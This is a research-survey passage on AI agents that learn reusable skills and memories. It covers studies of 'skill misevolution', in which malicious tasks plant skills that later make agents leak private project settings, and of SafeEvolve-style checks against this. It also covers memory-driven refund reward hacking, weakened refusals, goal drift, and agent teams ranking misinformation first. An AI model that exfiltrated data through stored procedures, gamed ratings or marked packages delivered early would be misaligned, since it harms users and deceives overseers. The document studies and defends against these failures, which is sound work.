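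### Thought alone or contact with results

The obvious explanation for these results is that an author needs to see a procedure in use to write a good one. SkillsBench and Skill∞ used different models, but that doesn't explain the large drop in one and the large gain in the other. Tao and colleagues also tested self-written skills with GPT-6 Luna, and these too did slightly worse than no skill. Skill∞ also beat human-written skills when the researchers changed the model (66.5% to 61.2%) and when they changed the harness (56.9% to 53.3%).

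Some of this is due to overhead, because the self-writing agents in that comparison had to write a skill during the test. SkillCreator wrote its skills beforehand and scored 2.5 points higher than using no skill, but that is still far below 60.7%.

Skill∞ also used about three times as many tokens as SkillCreator to prepare each skill. On a group of tasks where Skill∞ already worked well, allowing eight new versions instead of one raised its pass rate from 47.5% to 82.5%. Some of the advantage of trials could therefore come from having more attempts.

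Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. They compared SkillEvolver with their own automated version of Anthropic's skill-writing skill, giving both the same practice task. Using Claude Opus 4.6, the automated writer reached 33.9%, only four points above having no skill. SkillEvolver reached 48.2% after one round of trials and 56.9% after two. The automated writer also cost more, at $6.97 per task compared with $3.92 for two rounds of SkillEvolver, so spending more does not by itself produce better skills.

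Other agents did check the automated writer's work by designing evaluations, grading the results and analysing them. The difference may therefore depend more on who sets the test than on whether an author tests a skill. If a model wrongly treats measurements as millimetres, it will probably do the same in the exercises it invents. The same problem arises when a model writes both a planning method and the effects the method should achieve.

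Access to the tests is another rival explanation. Human authors wrote their skills independently of the benchmark, while the Skill∞ agent could read how a similar task was graded. A cleaner experiment, which none of these studies quite runs, would give two authors the same materials, have each write the same number of versions, and show only one of them what happened in the trials.

Even in Skill∞, the agent has to work out from the logs why a run failed, and the trials then show whether it was right. Random edits would almost never help, because a skill file can change in countless ways and the agent gets at most four new versions. The students who improved a wheel without understanding it had 25 trials per chain and only four weights to move.

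Someone who writes a skill without trials may still be drawing on other people's results. SkillsBench's contributors took their skills from public collections or from experience in their fields, and the flood skill records a method that hydrologists had settled on long before. A language model is trained on a great deal of text by people with that kind of experience, which may be why the general skills that Belikova and colleagues tested could help without any trials.

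An author also learns from trials only about the circumstances in which they take place. Belikova and colleagues used project managers' tasks to improve a skill for handling PDF files, which raised scores on those tasks by 11.7 points. Doing the same with data scientists' tasks raised scores by 6.2 points. When they swapped the two skills, each lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points, because project managers mostly need summaries and data scientists need the data. More varied experience helped in another of their tests, where skills based on runs by several models reached 73.1%, compared with at most 59.4% for skills based on a single model's runs. Even varied trials will not remove an unsafe step from a skill if the tests check only whether the work got done.

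## Saved skills that repeat an unsafe act after the instruction is gone

Suppose a user asks an AI agent for a script that runs whenever somebody updates a software project and sends the project's private settings to an outside address. The user also tells the agent to save this as the standard way of doing things, so the agent writes the script and saves the method as a skill. Many tasks later, someone makes a harmless request for the usual scripts for a fresh copy of a project. The agent follows the saved skill and writes a script that sends out the private settings, although it would have written a safe one without the skill.

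Mao, Zhao and colleagues call this *skill misevolution* and test it in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (August 2026). In the example, the first user wanted the settings to leak and the second did not, so the means remained in use after the end they served was gone.

### Erasing everything except the skills

An agent might repeat a harmful act because of a leftover file or an earlier conversation. To rule this out, Mao and colleagues start every task in a new, isolated computing environment with a new conversation, then delete both and keep only the skill library. Apart from chance, any later change in behaviour must therefore come through the library.

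They arrange the tasks in episodes of 21:

1. The agent receives three malicious tasks. A learning method then updates the skill library from the record of what the agent did.
2. The agent receives three harmless tasks of a related kind, and the method updates the library again.
3. Both steps happen twice more, with new tasks.
4. A fresh agent, which has the final library and nothing else, receives three new harmless tasks.

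There are 25 episodes, so the agent faces 525 tasks, of which 75 are final ones. Mao and colleagues checked beforehand that an agent without skills could do every harmless task safely. Let $H(q,L)$ be 1 if an agent with library $L$ causes harm on task $q$, and 0 if it does not. With $L_0$ as the starting library and $L_7$ as the final one, harm has carried over to a final task if

$$H(q,L_7)>H(q,L_0)$$

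A case counts as skill misevolution only if the agent also retrieved an unsafe skill for that task. Mao and colleagues record separately whether the agent wrote an unsafe skill, whether it retrieved one later, and whether it caused harm. An agent that never retrieves its unsafe skills may look as safe at the end as one that never wrote any, but its owner still has unsafe skills to fix.

The malicious tasks follow three patterns. In eight episodes, they use a familiar label such as "monitoring" for an unsafe procedure, while the harmless tasks use the label in its ordinary sense. In another eight, both kinds of task need similar automation but differ in which data it may touch or what powers it has. In the other nine, the malicious tasks collect, process and send out data, while the harmless ones need only part of that chain and keep the results local. A careful author would write the difference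 into the skill as a condition, like a precondition in SHOP2's methods, but the learning methods often saved the steps without that condition.

### What carried over

Mao and colleagues tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with five learning methods each, plus one built into Hermes. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills. In the final tasks, 19 retrieved them and 15 caused harm. A second judge, from a different family of models, counted 14 that caused harm.

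The amount of harm varied widely by method. Agents using a method called EvoSkill each caused harm in 25% to 31% of the final tasks, while those using SkillOpt caused none. With a third method, SkillClaw, OpenClaw caused harm in one of 75 final tasks, no more than it did without learning anything.

The best evidence that the malicious tasks caused the harm in the final tasks is a control experiment in which Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones. Average harm in the final tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, while the agents completed about as much work as before.

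The skills' usefulness was a poor indicator of their safety. In 12 of the 15 combinations that caused harm, the agent completed more of the final tasks than it did without skills.

The three stages are harder to separate than the design suggests. In 13% of the final tasks, Codex with EvoSkill retrieved a skill that the judge considered unsafe, but Codex caused harm in at least 25%. Perhaps the judge passed some dangerous skills, or some retrievals weren't recorded.

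### Limits of the test

All four agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the test mainly compares the software around the model. The agents also faced nine malicious tasks per episode, built on patterns that an automated attacker had found. Mao and colleagues kept a pattern only if the malicious task succeeded and the resulting skill either was unsafe or turned a harmless task harmful. The results therefore show that harm can carry over to later tasks, but not how often this would happen with ordinary users.

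Some of the learning methods also counted achieving the malicious goal as success. EvoSkill learns from failures, so it learned from a malicious task only when the agent had not done the harm, and it treated a refusal as a mistake to correct. This is somewhat realistic, since a malicious user would also complain about a refusal. But it doesn't explain all the harm, because AutoSkill learns from every session whatever the outcome, and agents using it still caused harm in 15% to 29% of the final tasks.

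The size of the effect is uncertain. In a further experiment with two of the combinations, three malicious tasks raised the rate of harm from 16% to 35%, and nine raised it to 41%. But the 16% comes from agents that had not yet saved any skills, and such agents caused almost no harm in the main test. The results for Claude Code with AutoSkill also differed, with harm in 16% of the final tasks in the main test and 35% in the further experiment, after the same number of malicious tasks in the same order. Neither discrepancy has an obvious explanation.

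### Checking skills when agents write and retrieve them

Mao and colleagues also built a safeguard, SafeEvolve, which works with any of the learning methods:

1. When the method proposes a skill, a language model reads it along with its history, gives it a risk score from 0 to 1, and marks any unsafe passages.
2. Another call to a model deletes those passages or narrows a rule that is too general. It may not add anything.
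3. The edited skill replaces the original if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise the original goes into the library with its risk score attached.
4. When an agent needs a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by estimated usefulness minus risk. A skill with a usefulness of 0.9 and a risk of 0.5 ranks below one with 0.6 and 0.1.
5. If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve counts it against every skill the agent retrieved for that task. It retires a skill after two such tasks, or when its risk reaches 0.6.

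They tested SafeEvolve on OpenClaw with two learning methods, AutoSkill and EvoSkill, and compared it with two existing security tools and with a control that managed skills by usefulness alone. The averages for the final tasks were as follows:

| Safeguard | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
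| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but each row covers only 150 tasks, and SafeEvolve had six harmful tasks to SecureClaw's seven. SecureClaw also let the agent complete far more work. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that the agent rarely retrieved an unsafe skill.

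The control, which didn't check for anything unsafe, removed most of the harm with only one of the learning methods, EvoSkill, where harm fell from 28% to zero. With AutoSkill, harm rose from 14.7% to 16% under the control, whereas SafeEvolve lowered it to 6.7%. An owner who didn't know in advance which kind of method they had would need the safety checks.

Mao and colleagues attribute the lost work to repairs that remove steps later tasks still need, but their results suggest that retiring skills caused more of it. When they switched retirement off, completed work rose from 40.7% to 60.7%, while harm rose only from 4.0% to 5.3%, or two more tasks in 150. SafeEvolve may have been retiring harmless skills because the agent had retrieved them alongside harmful ones. Repairs could plausibly have caused some of the loss too, because a skill file has no equivalent of STRIPS's triangle table to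 show which steps depend on which. SafeEvolve-UP, a variant that retires skills in stages and first tries out each repaired skill on a few harmless tasks, recovers most of the lost work.

Retirement did keep bad skills out of use. The agent never again retrieved any of the 169 skills that reached two harmful tasks. But a learning method may already have copied an unsafe step from a retired skill into a newer one. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey published in October (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), reports that there is still little evidence on how to repair these newer skills. It also recommends treating permission to store something as separate from permission to act on it. Even if a procedure has been useful once, the agent may still need permission to use it elsewhere.

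### An agent that learned to give refunds

Stored experience can change an agent's behaviour even without an attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that store their past actions and the feedback they received, and look up similar cases when a new request comes in. The paper calls the resulting problems *memory misevolution*.

In one experiment, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of simulated customers, and researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. From then on it associated refunds with high ratings. In a similar example, an agent offers refunds to customers who haven't asked for one.

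Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each paired a set of memories with a new request for which the remembered approach was wrong. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, no model ever did so.

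The researchers chose the memories to mislead the agent, so the 60% isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a real company. The test with simulated customers is better evidence that an agent can collect misleading memories by itself, but it was one run in one setting.

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the test on 11 newer models. They also tried adding a reminder to the prompt. The customer-service cases changed the most, and the table gives the share of unsafe responses for six of the models:

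| Model | No memories | With memories | With memories and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The sales cases are weaker evidence because 10 of the 11 models gave unsafe answers to at least 40% of them without any memories. In finance, GPT-5.2 did not change.

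Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields. An agent can therefore read that refunds earned high ratings and still decide not to give this customer one. Shao and colleagues had tried to encourage this by telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, which cut unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. Liu and colleagues' reminder cut GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales from 100% to zero but made no difference in customer service, and two other models gave more unsafe answers in sales when reminded.

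### Learning how to act but not when to refuse

Memories of harmless work can also make agents less safe. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent repair ordinary software for three rounds and summarize the strategies that had worked. With these strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. It successfully produced such code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%.

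Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same tendency in all seven models they tested. The agents gathered experience from harmless web browsing or household tasks and then received harmful requests. On one set of web requests, GPT-4o carried out 37% before it had any experience and 51% afterwards. To test whether a longer prompt alone could explain the increase, the researchers replaced the experience with the same amount of extra instructions, and GPT-4o carried out 38%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 17% without experience, 22% with it and 17% with the extra instructions.

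Zhao and colleagues examined cases where experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most, the experience covered how to proceed but not when to stop. In some cases, though, it had only helped the agent format its output correctly, which suggests that the agent had been safe before because it was incompetent. When the researchers added experience of refusing harmful tasks, the agents became safer but also refused more harmless requests.

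In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the harmful goal came from the user's final request, not from the earlier harmless experience. The control experiment by Mao and colleagues used harmless final requests, so its finding that practice on harmless tasks led to almost no harm does not conflict with this result.

### Whether the agent has the harmful end or only the steps

The simplest explanation for why the later agent repeats the unsafe act in the skill misevolution test is that it has only the steps. The final request contains no harmful goal, and the agent can't remember the malicious user. The skill usually makes the unsafe step look like normal practice. A judge rated from 1 to 5 how legitimate such steps appeared, and most combinations averaged about 4, a score meaning that only a reviewer looking for security problems would object. The agent can follow the skill as a technician follows a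 capacity rule whose reason nobody remembers.

The results don't prove this, because they show what agents did, not what they were trying to do. A better test would change the circumstances, as in the maze with blue doors that Hubinger and colleagues imagined. Suppose the outside address in the first example stopped working. An agent that wanted outsiders to have the private settings would look for another way to send them. An agent only following the skill would probably report an error or fix the line that caused it. None of these studies ran such a test.

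The refund agent is harder to classify. Nobody involved wanted the company to lose money. The agent's memories include ratings as well as actions, so it might have been copying a step that had worked, or it might have begun to pursue high ratings as an end. Shao and colleagues describe the behaviour as a form of *reward hacking*, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing what people want. That description better fits an agent pursuing ratings. If free delivery started to earn higher ratings than refunds, such an agent would switch to it, while one that had only learned to give refunds would keep giving them.

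Two studies of simulated stock trading come closer to separating ends from steps, because they compare what agents do with the goals they state or recognize. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told agents to minimize a portfolio's carbon emissions, but first to maximize profit until the fund reached a certain size, as a means to that end. Three of the four models often failed to switch fully, and did worse the longer they had pursued profit. They were more likely to keep profitable stocks they should have sold than to buy more of them.

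The agents seem to have drifted mainly because they imitated their own earlier behaviour. When the researchers replaced the trading history with meaningless text of the same length, the agents mostly kept to their goal much better. In a version of the test with added pressure to pursue profit, however, the models that drifted most also tended to state the wrong goal when asked at the end. These older models may have come to treat the temporary means as the end, or may have inferred their goal from what they had been doing.

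Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found a different result with newer models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, models from 2025 took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, a weaker model that had been told first to reduce emissions and then to maximize profit, but had not switched properly. Most of the newer models identified profit as the current goal and put new money into profitable stocks. But they didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited, although they had been instructed to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten rounds.

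Most of these agents therefore had the right goal but left in place the results of earlier trades that no longer served it. They also had an advantage over an agent that loads a skill, because they could see the original instructions and the full trading record. Checking their portfolios would have revealed the problem, but asking them about their goal would not have.

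## Whether an AI that writes the procedures represents the goal

An AI agent that follows a saved skill usually still does some reasoning of its own. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that does none and converses by looking up replies its programmers wrote beforehand. Philosophers still disagree about whether such a machine would have any intelligence of its own. A similar question arises when AI agents follow procedures that another AI agent wrote, and the answer affects where to look for the goal the agents are serving.

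### A machine with a reply to everything

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, perhaps for an hour, and tries to tell which is which. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that a machine could pass without any intelligence. It would work like this:

1. The programmers list everything the judge could type first and write one sensible reply to each. To keep the replies consistent, they imitate one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
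2. After each reply, they list everything the judge could type next and write a reply to each of those. They continue until they have covered an hour of conversation.
3. During the test, the machine finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and prints the next stored reply.

If the judge can choose among $N$ remarks at each turn and takes $n$ turns, the programmers need about $N^n$ replies for the last turn alone. Block guessed that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. If the judge types half of them, the table needs about $(10^{15})^{50}=10^{750}$ replies, far more than there are particles in the universe.

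Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun. He compared it with a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers because a person at the other end hears the questions. The machine's programmers, however, never hear the questions and influence the conversation only through what they stored before it began.

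Block argued that a machine designed by people could still have intelligence of its own if they gave it general ways of learning and solving problems. A child's intelligence is likewise the child's own, however much the parents did to produce it. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that works out a new delivery routine can be the routine's author even though people built and trained the agent.

### Where the table came from

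Nobody could build Block's machine. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) reports the computer scientist Stuart Shieber's calculation that, given the physical limits on storing and transmitting information, a machine with memorized answers could pass a test of only a few seconds. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) points out that a table of memorized answers would work but would need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had already accepted that the machine might be physically impossible, because his argument required only that it be logically possible.

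The size of the table still matters for ordinary procedures. In a forum comment posted as NedBlock (2010), Block explained that his programmers answer every sequence of letters and spaces the judge has time to type, so they cover anything the judge might type without having to think of every topic. A real library covers a tiny part of what might happen, so its users eventually need someone to write a new entry. Even Block's machine would need new entries to discuss the latest news, unless the programmers had it imitate a castaway who hadn't heard any.

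In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks where such a table could have come from. His subject is consciousness rather than intelligence, but the question is useful for procedures too. Almost all possible tables produce gibberish, so something must explain why this one produces sensible conversation. If someone computed the table from a description of a human brain, Yudkowsky compares it to a mobile phone, which produces talk about consciousness because there is a person on the line. If someone generated a vast number of random tables and picked one that worked, the explanation is whatever did the picking. He thinks a table that arose by pure chance would not be conscious.

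McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, describes another way to make the table. If a program could imitate Aunt Bertha by working out each reply, another program could convert it into a table through a series of "perfectly mindless" steps, like those that software developers' tools already use to make programs run faster. No human would have thought of the replies. For an hour, the table would behave exactly like the original program, and McDermott finds no step in the conversion at which the program's intelligence would disappear.

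McDermott uses a similar argument against tables written by people. An actor who secretly answered the judge's questions would be cheating. It would still be cheating if a crowd of actors recorded answers to every possible question one, two or three turns ahead of the judge. He finds no boundary between this and recording the whole table in advance, so he thinks a judge who talks to such a table is really talking to the actors.

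Arguments by small steps are risky, because a man can go bald one hair at a time although no single hair makes the difference. McDermott's two conclusions are also in some tension. The actors and the conversion program could produce tables with the same entries, but he would treat the actors' table as a recording and allow that the program's might be intelligent. Block says in a footnote that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident. He thinks its intelligence depends on how it processes information now. This view makes it easier to distinguish what a procedure's author had in mind from what the system using the procedure contains today.

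### The argument from authorship

Yudkowsky's question suggests an argument about goals:

1. Someone or something worked out that the steps of a procedure serve its end.
2. This was the procedure's author.
3. The author represented the end while working out the steps.
4. A system that follows the procedure therefore depends on a goal-representing component.

If the argument is sound, an organisation can move its reasoning about goals to another place or time but can't eliminate it. A system in which an AI agent writes the procedures would then represent the goal again.

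The claim that somebody worked out the means is more convincing for long procedures than for short ones. A procedure with ten steps and four options for each has $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible versions. If a hundred of them work, a version chosen at random has about one chance in 10,000 of working. But someone choosing at random between zero and three spare servers would choose two a quarter of the time.

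Selection can also produce a long procedure, as it produced fast wheels in the Lille experiment. Yudkowsky thinks that whatever deliberately chose a good lookup table for conversation would probably be conscious. That is plausible because it is hard to judge whether a reply makes sense without understanding it, whereas a stopwatch is enough to identify a fast wheel. The source of a procedure is therefore whatever made good versions more likely than bad ones, and that may be something that doesn't reason.

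The agent that wrote the file may not be its author. McDermott describes a program that plays a game much better than its programmer and realizes that it can force a win. The programmer never had that belief, so the program deserves the credit for it. An AI agent that copies a standard haulage routine from its training data is closer to a secretary taking dictation than to this program.

An AI that writes a procedure also need not represent the overall goal. When ChatHTN's language model planned a flight for a package, it represented only the goal of that one task.

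### A past author and a present goal

Even if a procedure's author represented the whole goal, the system may not contain that goal now. Suppose a program works out how much fuel each truck should buy to reach its shop with no fuel to spare. Someone runs the program on all 45 combinations of nine possible fuel levels and five shops, stores the answers in a table and deletes the program. Drivers who use the table buy the same amounts as before.

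The manager now decides that trucks should arrive with 20 litres in reserve. The program would have needed one new number, but the table needs up to 45 new entries and someone to work them out. Let $g$ be the goal and $x$ the situation. A system with a goal-representing component chooses its action by

$$a=f(g,x)$$

so its choice can change as soon as the goal does. A system with only a stored procedure uses

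$$a=p(x),\qquad p=A(g_0)$$

where $g_0$ is the goal that the author $A$ had when writing the procedure $p$. Changing the goal has no effect until an author writes a new procedure.

The table's author could have allowed for some changes by adding a column for reserves of 0, 10 and 20 litres. The table would then have 135 entries and would match the program's response to the manager's decision, but it would have no entry for a reserve of 30 litres. A table with a column for goals can therefore appear to work out the means to each goal, as long as nobody asks for a goal that its author left out.

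The case is different when the author keeps revising the procedures. If an AI agent rewrites them every Monday, a change of goal reaches the workers within a week. The agent has the goal all week and acts on it, with a delay, through the procedures, so the organisation arguably represents the goal all week too.

The author also needs to know what is happening while the procedures are in use. Block imagined programmers who keep adding replies to the table during the test but never see the judge's remarks. He thought the machine, not the programmers, would still be responding to the judge. Likewise, an author that knows the current goal but gets no reports on deliveries can keep the procedures in line with the goal but can't adjust them to road conditions.

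### Four ways to write the procedures

Suppose that a haulage company uses AI agents to run its deliveries. Its goal is to deliver every package by noon and to leave enough fuel at the depot for the ambulances that share it. The agents that manage the trucks take their procedures from a library, and nobody tells them the goal. The company could fill the library in four ways:

| Who writes the procedures | If the stated goal changes | If the author disappears | If something unforeseen happens |
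|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that knows the whole goal | The author revises whatever no longer fits | The workers keep using the old procedures | The author can work out new steps once it hears of the problem |
| Several agents with separate tickets | Only the agents that get new tickets revise their procedures | One set of procedures goes out of date while the others improve | Each agent can fix its own part but may miss problems that involve several parts |
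| One agent that sees only a score | Nothing changes until someone changes the score | The procedures stop improving | The author reacts only if the score falls |
| Nobody: workers copy whoever did best | Nothing changes until the measure of success does | There is no author to lose, but without the measure the copying has no direction | Workers whose procedures happen to cope get copied after others have failed |

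The author that knows the whole goal might write, "Buy the fuel the trip needs, plus 10 litres. If the depot has less than 500 litres, leave out the extra 10." If a tanker fails to arrive and the depot is down to 60 litres, workers following the rule would still buy what their trips need. The author could see that the ambulances need those 60 litres and send the trucks to a public filling station. If the company had deleted the author, the rule would still reflect the author's concern for the ambulances, but it would not direct the trucks to the filling station.

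The author could protect against this by writing the reason for the limit into the procedure. A capable worker might then think of the filling station by itself. In that case the company would still have a goal-representing component, made up of the written reason and a worker that uses it to choose what to do. If the workers were simple scripts, the written reason would have no effect.

A manager agent splits the job into separate tickets for agents that write the loading, route and fuel procedures. The fuel ticket is to make sure no truck runs out on the road, so the fuel agent writes "fill the tank". This satisfies the ticket but is bad for the ambulances, which the ticket doesn't mention. The manager represented the whole goal when it divided the work, but if nobody compares the finished library with that goal, the goal affects the procedures only through the wording of the tickets.

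### What happens when agents divide the work

There is some evidence that AI agents lose constraints in this way. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents that used the same model. In each of the 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with good conduct. In ten, the agents worked as consultants for clients such as a bank that wanted to earn more from borrowers who often pay late fees. In the other two, they wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

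Each task had a business score and a score for adherence to a behaviour specification. For the consultants' proposals, language models graded adherence using criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. For the software, the researchers counted the recommended articles that contained misinformation and the sepsis cases that the program missed.

With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, teams had higher business scores and lower adherence on average than single agents. Single agents refused more of the consulting requests, and a refusal earned full marks for adherence. But refusals explain only about a fifth of the adherence gap in the consulting tasks, where single agents led by 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7 with refusals included and by 2.27 without them. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also judged the teams' proposals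 less ethical.

The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, managers split up the tasks, and agents tended to ignore any constraint that wasn't written into their own part. For example, agents that prepared financial projections didn't consider the ethics of the proposal. Second, some agents with broader roles raised concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and stopped writing to them.

In the news task, the instructions were to get as many views as possible for 50 recommended articles while keeping misinformation below 5%. In one run, a member of the team wrote documentation that promised to minimize the spread of misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the articles by

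$$\text{priority}=0.7\,m+0.3\,c$$

where $m$ is an article's misinformation score and $c$ is a confidence score. If $c$ is 0.9, an article with a misinformation score of 0.9 gets a priority of 0.90, and one with a score of 0.1 gets only 0.34. The code therefore put the most misleading articles first. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% of a single agent's, and the team's articles had 4.1 million views to the single agent's 2.7 million.

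The formula would be a sensible way to choose which articles to fact-check first, so the agent that wrote it may have misunderstood what the list was for. If so, the team got more views even though no agent had chosen the formula for that purpose. The formula increased views because the researchers had given misinformation higher view counts on average. Good results on a business goal are then poor evidence that any agent worked out how to achieve it, even if every agent on the team can reason.

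Shen and colleagues did not vary how much of the goal each agent received, so it isn't possible to tell from the transcripts whether dividing the work caused the difference. The difference also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks but was as large as before in the news task. The two GPT models they tested showed no consistent difference, though one, GPT-4.1, had low adherence scores even when it worked alone.

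The experiments also did not include stored procedures. The closest thing to them was the software the agents wrote, which the researchers then ran on new articles and patients. The news program kept recommending misinformation because the mistake was in its code. A library of procedures could preserve the omission of a constraint in the same way, and for longer, but the study didn't measure how often that would happen.

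### Authors that see only a score, and no author at all

An AI author that sees only a score has a goal, but it may not be the company's. Suppose the score is the percentage of packages that arrive by noon. If trucks fill their tanks, 98% arrive in time and the ambulances run short of fuel three times a month. If trucks buy only the fuel they need, 96% arrive in time and the ambulances never run short. The author will choose full tanks. If each shortage subtracts a point from the score, full tanks earn 95 and the other procedure earns 96, so the author will switch, even if it doesn't know that ambulances exist.

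Whoever designed the score had the ambulances in mind, and that concern influences the author through the score. The author might also find that it can raise the score by marking packages as delivered before they arrive. An author that knew the whole goal would have a reason not to do this. The agents that improved skills through repeated trials fit this arrangement only partly, because they could read the tasks as well as the scores.

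Copying could also improve the company's procedures without an author, as it may have improved cassava processing. If the company had 20 depots, the five with the most late packages could copy their procedures every month from the five with the fewest. The count of late packages would still represent an end, as the speed on the screen did in the wheel experiment.

Depots don't even need this count if they copy from any neighbour still in business. Depots that waste money close, so the surviving procedures tend to be profitable, although nothing in the system has to represent profit as a goal. This is the clearest exception to the argument from authorship. It may be rare among AI agents, because a language model that copies a procedure can also detect and correct an odd step, which makes it partly an author.

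### The case for each answer

The strongest reason to think that an AI author brings back a representation of the goal is that changing circumstances keep requiring new procedures. A lucky guess might produce one good procedure, but if each new situation calls for ten steps and a random procedure has a one in 10,000 chance of working, the chance of guessing right three times in a row is one in a trillion. A company that repeatedly adapts well must therefore be getting information about its goal from somewhere. If an AI agent that knows the whole goal writes the procedures, the information comes from that agent. The agent might also reason that spare fuel helps with almost any delivery and write a reserve into every procedure. Someone who examined only the agents that manage the trucks would find no sign of that reasoning.

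The strongest reason for doubt is that no agent needs to hold this information as a goal. It can arrive as a falling score or through the closure of depots whose procedures failed. Separate authors can each improve their own part without using the overall goal. And in stable conditions, a company can run for years on procedures whose author it has deleted, just as Block's machine can converse without its programmers.

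An AI that writes procedures does not necessarily represent the overall goal. It does if it knows that goal and keeps using it when it revises the procedures. The company could test this by telling only the AI about a new goal and checking whether the next revision serves it. The new goal should be one that nobody had planned for, because otherwise the AI might only be switching between procedures that someone prepared earlier, like the fuel table with a column for each of three reserve sizes.
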